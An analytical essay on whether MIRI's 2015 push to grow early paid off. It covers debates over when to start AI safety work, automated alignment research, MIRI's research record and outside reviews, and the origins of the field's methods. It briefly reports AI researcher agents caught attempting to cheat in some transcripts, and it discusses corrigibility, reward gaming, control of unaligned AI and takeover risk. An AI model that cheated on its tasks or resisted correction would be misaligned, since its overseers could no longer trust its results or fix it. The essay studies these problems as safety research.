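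Soares thought it was fairly easy to divide the study of existing AI systems' behaviour among many people, but harder to divide the search for the right concepts for understanding minds. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often builds on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation knows enough to replace them, and he thought alignment might need several such rounds.

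This helps explain why early money might be worth more even if much larger sums came later. Even if later funders pay for thousands of researchers, they cannot recover the years in which nobody was working on the slow part. However, this supports starting early more than it supports growing early. MIRI already had researchers working on theory in 2015, and if extra people cannot speed up such work, it is unclear how much sooner a team of ten would finish than a team of five. Extra people could still help if they pursued different ideas, since any one of them might find the insight that the rest needed.

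A reader objected that Soares had taken his examples from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually hard to divide. The reader argued that engineering work is easier to divide, as rapid wartime progress in technology shows. One reply was that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew even in principle how to solve it. Another reader thought a complete theory might be unnecessary. If people could align current systems well enough, they could use those systems to help align the next ones, as long as safety stayed ahead of capability.

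The same limit could also slow the development of AI. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), if automated researchers cannot usefully work in parallel in very large numbers, AI progress may accelerate more slowly, or may not turn into an explosion at all. But automated researchers could also become more intelligent or better at choosing experiments, which would help even if adding more of them did not.

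### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that most of this work is premature. In his view, early spending needs a special justification because people will know more about AI later, and money invested now will pay for more research then. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought people should build a field only shortly before they need it. He also worried that raising the alarm too soon would teach the public to ignore later warnings.

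Hanson accepts one exception. If AI might leap from weakness to overwhelming power without warning, people have to prepare in advance. Even if the average expected wait were 200 years, there would be a half-percent chance of the leap happening next year. But he thinks such a leap is unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small improvements. The best locomotives, for example, got better fairly smoothly over time. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022), he expects many competing companies to sell AI systems of similar ability, and their owners to notice and fix most problems as they appear. He asks why early work on controlling AI would be especially valuable if progress is gradual.

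Wei Dai replied in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019) that gradual progress could be dangerous too. If aligned systems are more expensive to build and run, they may never catch up with unaligned systems that reach the market first. AI might also take over the economy too quickly for people to respond, even if the takeover is slow on an AI timescale.

In the discussion that followed, Hanson said that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources, not time. Dai answered that this does not hold for talent, because keeping one researcher out of alignment today does not produce two later. A funder would also gain little by saving, since money would be plentiful once the danger was obvious, but good researchers would still be scarce. This argument is close to Soares's first reason. Another commenter added that fifty Einsteins would not have discovered general relativity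 fifty times as fast.

Hanson also warned that people in almost every research area ask for more money, so outsiders should not simply believe them. This warning applies less to people who give up income to do the work. Dai mentioned that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was spending his own money on other people's research.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) disputes a similar comparison to the year 1500, arguing that people then were not a decade or two away from a technology that might kill everyone if they failed to control it. Hanson replied in the comments that his critics were assuming a single dominant AI and needed to explain why its owners would not notice and control its early growth.

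Much of this dispute is about when human-level AI will arrive. In 2019 Hanson thought it was at least a century away, and he offered to bet against a 35% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 20 years. Progress since then has made his timeline very hard to defend. If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, then by his own rule that a field should be built shortly before it is needed, people should have started at about the time Soares was asking for money. But Hanson was closer to the truth about how AI would develop. Several companies now sell competing systems, and researchers have learned a great deal by studying them. Research designed before those systems existed now looks less valuable, as Ord had warned.

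### What to do now and what to leave to AI

Ord returned to the question, with a much closer date, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His median date for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years. If AI is about as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the following fifty years, which is close to Ord's forecast, the probability ratio in Cotton-Barratt's models rises from 0.22 to about 1. With the other medians unchanged, direct work on the early problem becomes 15 times as valuable, or three times as valuable when only growth counts.

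Ord nevertheless thinks that people working on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord stressed that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive does not justify waiting.

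Forethought's rough research note *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* distinguishes between researchers and donors. Researchers who can start at once probably have the most influence over the risk of an AI takeover if full automation of AI research is only a few years away. Donors have more influence if it is closer to ten years away, because organisations need time to train people with the money. Soares was asking for donations in 2015, when organisations still had time to do this.

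By 2026 researchers could also hand some alignment work to AI. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The task was to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Two human researchers spent a week on it and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked well on mathematics but only half as well on coding, and it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

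A follow-up from Anthropic, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, came closer to practical use. Claude Sonnet 5 worked to make an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 safer. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the version that Anthropic released closed 72%. Across the wider study, which covered ten kinds of failure, a monitoring system found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

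These experiments gave the AI a score to improve, but much alignment research does not have one. David Demitri Africa relays the argument that theory is slower to automate because it is hard to check whether somebody has abstracted away the right details, whereas in machine learning, running many experiments can partly make up for a lack of intuition. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries that AI may become good at science in general too late in an intelligence explosion, leaving little time for alignment. He still thinks people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, because he thinks relying on the alternatives is unwise.

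If AI systems will soon do most alignment research, the value of what people did in 2015 depends a good deal on how the human and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* grants that there is some logic to the view that the early work could turn out to be trivial. Suppose that people do 100 years' worth of research before AI does 10,000. If the two add up, the human work increases the total by 1%. But if the early researchers find better problems or better tests that make all the later work 10% more useful, their contribution is worth another 1,000 years of research.

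Soares hoped for that second kind of influence when he wrote about setting the field's methods and agenda. Somebody also has to judge whether the automated research is good enough to trust. In a June 2026 interview summarised by Reed, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said that AI companies' alignment plans might work. But he saw no compelling evidence that they would still work as AI moved beyond human level, which he said could happen within two to three years.

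## What MIRI did with its growth, and who shaped the field

MIRI grew in 2015, but more slowly than planned. According to its review of the year, it started with three researchers and ended with six. The $500,000 fundraising target it passed that summer was meant to fund a team of about ten. Four researchers joined, and Soares moved from research to management. MIRI had hired or agreed to hire three of the four before the fundraiser began. The fourth, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, joined in December.

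Donors also paid for work outside the core team. After the summer drive, MIRI began to pay its research associates, who worked at other institutions and had mostly been volunteers. It was still advertising for a type theorist in August 2016. MIRI's closest equivalent to the promised visiting scholar programme was a 22-day colloquium series in Berkeley in May and June 2016. The series had more than fifty participants from 25 institutions, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*.

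Hiring, as well as money, limited MIRI's growth. In June 2015, a month before *Why Now Matters*, Soares said in an online Q&A that MIRI was short of talented people, though he expected it to be short of money again by the end of the year if hiring went well. In 2016 MIRI expected to spend slightly less than it had budgeted because it had hired fewer researchers than planned. In late 2017 it set out to hire ten research staff over two years, and a year later it had added two. More money in 2015 might therefore have produced less growth than the fundraising targets implied.

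### What the researchers produced

MIRI graded its own research for 2015 against what it had expected:

| Area | Main question | Expected progress | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | How should an agent judge mathematical claims it cannot yet prove, and learn about a world that contains it? | Modest | Sizable |
| Decision theory | How should an agent choose between actions? | Modest | Modest |
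| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? | Modest | Modest |
| Error tolerance | How can a system stay safe when its designers have made mistakes? | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | How can people tell a system what they value? | Limited | Limited |

MIRI's results on error tolerance were disappointing, especially on corrigibility. A corrigible AI system accepts correction from its makers, even when its current goals give it a reason to resist. MIRI put some effort into this problem but made no large advance. It thought the problem might be harder than expected, or might have to wait for progress on logical uncertainty.

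In June 2015 Soares had a more ambitious hope, that within five years MIRI would have a "fully naturalized AIXI", a theory of how to build an aligned agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI is an equation by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that defines an ideally intelligent agent under assumptions that do not hold in the real world, such as that the agent is separate from its environment. Soares said that he could not at the time have written a program that reliably pursued even a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible.

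The best-known result came from Garrabrant, who had the main idea on his walk to work. It concerned two requirements for an agent's probabilities. They should respect logic, so if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1. They should also respect observed patterns, so an agent that has seen enough digits of π should guess that 3 and 8 occur equally often, even without a proof. In 2015 MIRI had a separate method for each requirement, and the two methods seemed incompatible.

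The 2016 paper "Logical Induction" combined them by treating probabilities as market prices. In this market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true, while a theorem prover slowly settles which statements hold. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Any pattern in the prices that a trader could exploit forever would break this condition, so the prices have to become logically consistent over time and reflect mathematical patterns before anyone proves them. The paper gives an algorithm that produces such prices, but it is far too slow for practical use.

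In an October 2016 discussion hosted by MIRI (2016), Soares counted the paper as serious progress on two, or perhaps three, of the five large problems he had named the year before. Three of its five authors had joined MIRI in 2015. Their contribution is the best case for MIRI's growth that year, although MIRI had committed to hiring two of them before the summer fundraiser. MIRI did not reach a naturalized AIXI by 2020.

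### What outsiders thought of it

Open Philanthropy made the most thorough outside assessment in 2016. MIRI chose five recent results for review, favouring work by newer staff so that the reviewers could judge what an extra researcher would add. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student took part in the reviews, and one programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

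The reviewers generally found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, except for a paper on a program that reasons about a copy of itself. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data. Deep learning has since become the basis of every leading AI system.

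MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its staff. This may have been true, but it left donors with little evidence to base a decision on. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that experts should need so much explanation, and bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable.

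He lost, because an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety wrote a very positive review of logical induction, which persuaded Open Philanthropy to give much more money sooner than planned. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* explains that most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but that it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, because the research was so different from other safety work.

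Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment is relevant to Soares's appeal for growth because it considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against that grant because it had doubts about the research. It gave a smaller one, partly to recognise MIRI's help to other researchers and its earlier work explaining the alignment problem, which Open Philanthropy traced back to 2001. It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

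### Three changes of direction

MIRI's research shifted partly towards machine learning in 2016. MIRI (2016) planned to spend about half its effort on a new agenda led by Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had joined in 2015. She and her colleagues assumed that advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning systems.

MIRI made a larger change in 2017, when it began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting millions of numbers to reduce errors. Its leaders wanted an alternative because they doubted that developers could make advanced AI safe without understanding how it reasoned. MIRI (2017) hoped to steer leading developers towards designs that people could understand from the start, because it expected most other designs to need years of extra work to align.

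In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He feared that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, as probability theory had helped people invent machine learning. He thought a result like interval arithmetic would be safe to share, because it tracks the possible error in a calculation without speeding up other computations. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find, he preferred to wait before publishing. Researchers also told him that they thought more freely in closed meetings.

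Soares expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. It also meant giving up much of the influence he had described in 2015. He wrote that MIRI was not trying to build the field or persuade machine learning researchers to take safety more seriously. He thought that plenty of other people were doing this, and that clear ideas would spread quickly once they were ready. This gives some support to his earlier belief that the opportunity to shape the field would be brief, but MIRI also had other priorities by then, three years after the fundraiser.

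In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame the theory, the way MIRI had carried it out, or the difficulty of the subject. A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on MIRI's (2025) fundraiser, called the earlier agent foundations work a clear success for its time and thought the later push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

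MIRI then spent about two years looking for other plans and writing up its views. In 2023 it made policy and communications its main priorities, and it set out the new strategy in January 2024. Its leaders had lost hope that technical research would succeed in time, and after ChatGPT's release the public and policymakers had taken warnings about AI more seriously than those leaders expected. MIRI now wanted to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). One staff member, Lisa, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. Most of the agent foundations team left in 2024.

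### MIRI in 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller. MIRI now has a communications team and a group that studies technical questions about governance, such as how countries could check that others are obeying a ban. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four possible paths and finds that all but one carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In the exception, countries build the means to halt dangerous AI work and then use them. MIRI's *Announcing* (June 2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel.

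MIRI's winter 2025 fundraiser was its first in six years. It raised $3.4 million towards a $6 million goal, including a $1.6 million matching grant of the kind MIRI had given up in 2015. Early in 2026, MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) estimates that the fundraiser and these donations together roughly tripled its reserves. Its projected budget for 2026 was about $8 million, nearly five times what it spent in 2015. Most of its effort now goes into work that the 2015 fundraiser hardly mentioned.

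Soares no longer expects technical work to be ready in time unless governments stop the race. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current understanding, the expected result is human extinction. MIRI's 2024 strategy includes a stronger view, held by Soares and Yudkowsky, that humans should not attempt technical alignment until they have found ways to make themselves smarter. Soares has not paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026).

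### Where the field's methods came from

While MIRI looked for new foundations, other researchers worked with the machine learning systems they already had. In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems that researchers could study in experiments: how to avoid harmful side effects, stop a system from gaming its reward, supervise it when people can't check its work often, let it explore safely, and keep it reliable in unfamiliar situations. Four of the six, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were also the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy.

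A year later Christiano, Jan Leike and others at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how a system could learn a goal that nobody had written down. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better clip in each. The researchers trained one network to predict these choices and a second to act in ways the first would rate highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later used the same approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models follow instructions, and it became a standard way to train AI assistants.

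OpenAI and DeepMind built safety teams in these years. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, where safety researchers could work on the company's large models. Stuart Russell started a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. His group studied machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from them. In one of the group's models, a person and a robot share the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to watch the person and accept correction. MIRI had fewer people than the large laboratories and did not train large models, so it could not have led much of this work.

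MIRI still influenced some of it. Russell became one of its research advisers in 2015. Before Christiano and Leike worked on human feedback, Christiano wrote a paper with MIRI's researchers on agents that reason about equally powerful agents, and Leike used the result to solve an open problem in game theory. Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors wrote an early paper on corrigibility, and DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and Russell's students then took up the subject.

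MIRI also contributed to work on what researchers now call inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal it was trained on. Soares compared training to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use birth control. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, analyzed the problem in a 2019 paper, and it became a common concern at AI companies. Hubinger worked at MIRI and is now an alignment research lead at Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris, another former MIRI researcher, went on to lead Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are not aligned.

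Soares's fear that short-term projects would absorb the new interest in safety was mostly mistaken. Researchers at AI companies spend much of their time on existing models, partly because their employers sell those models, but many are preparing for far more capable systems. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, when a colleague resigned in September 2026, Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. MIRI would say the short-term bias survived in the choice of methods. Its 2024 strategy describes most alignment research as either missing the central difficulties or assuming them away.

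MIRI's newer message may have spread further than its technical agenda. The writer Scott Alexander recalls that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely, and prepared to do as much alignment research as possible just before superintelligence. In *Against SURA* (2026), he complains that some newer members of the field have never heard of this as a serious plan. But he attributes the change mainly to ChatGPT's effect on public opinion, so MIRI was at most partly responsible.

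### Two readings of the record

On a sympathetic reading, MIRI's early presence mattered far more than its theorems. It described the alignment problem when few others did, gave researchers some of their questions and vocabulary, and trained people who later worked elsewhere. Open Philanthropy accepted much of this while doubting the research. But MIRI did a good deal of this work, including the paper on corrigibility, before the 2015 fundraiser. That early work shows that an early organisation can have a large influence, but Soares made the stronger claim that more growth in 2015 would add much to that influence. Garrabrant's later work is better evidence for his claim, if donations brought Garrabrant to MIRI sooner.

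Critics reply that MIRI prepared for the wrong kind of AI. A commenter on MIRI's (2024) communications strategy argued that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to program a self-improving system, dismissed neural networks and underrated computing power. The leading systems came instead from companies that trained neural networks with enormous amounts of data and computing power. But MIRI also worked on different designs for safety reasons. By 2018 Soares was alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing, and he wanted an alternative because he doubted that anyone could make such systems safe. MIRI failed to provide one, but his reason for looking will seem much stronger if today's safety methods stop working on systems smarter than people.

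The historical record is not enough to settle which of these readings is right, because nobody can observe what would have happened without MIRI, or with twice as many researchers there in 2015. Hubinger might have found the field through Bostrom's book or Russell's centre. Christiano might have developed learning from human feedback in much the same way without ever working with MIRI. A few more researchers at MIRI might have drawn in somebody who changed the field, or might have spent five years on another project that failed.

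The failure of MIRI's later research is also weak evidence about whether it was worth trying. A project with a one-in-ten chance of success can be a good bet if success would be valuable enough. To judge the bet, a donor would need to know how likely success looked at the time and what else the same people could have done. MIRI's leaders and Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed about this in 2016, and because MIRI kept most of its later work private, outsiders still have little evidence to settle it.
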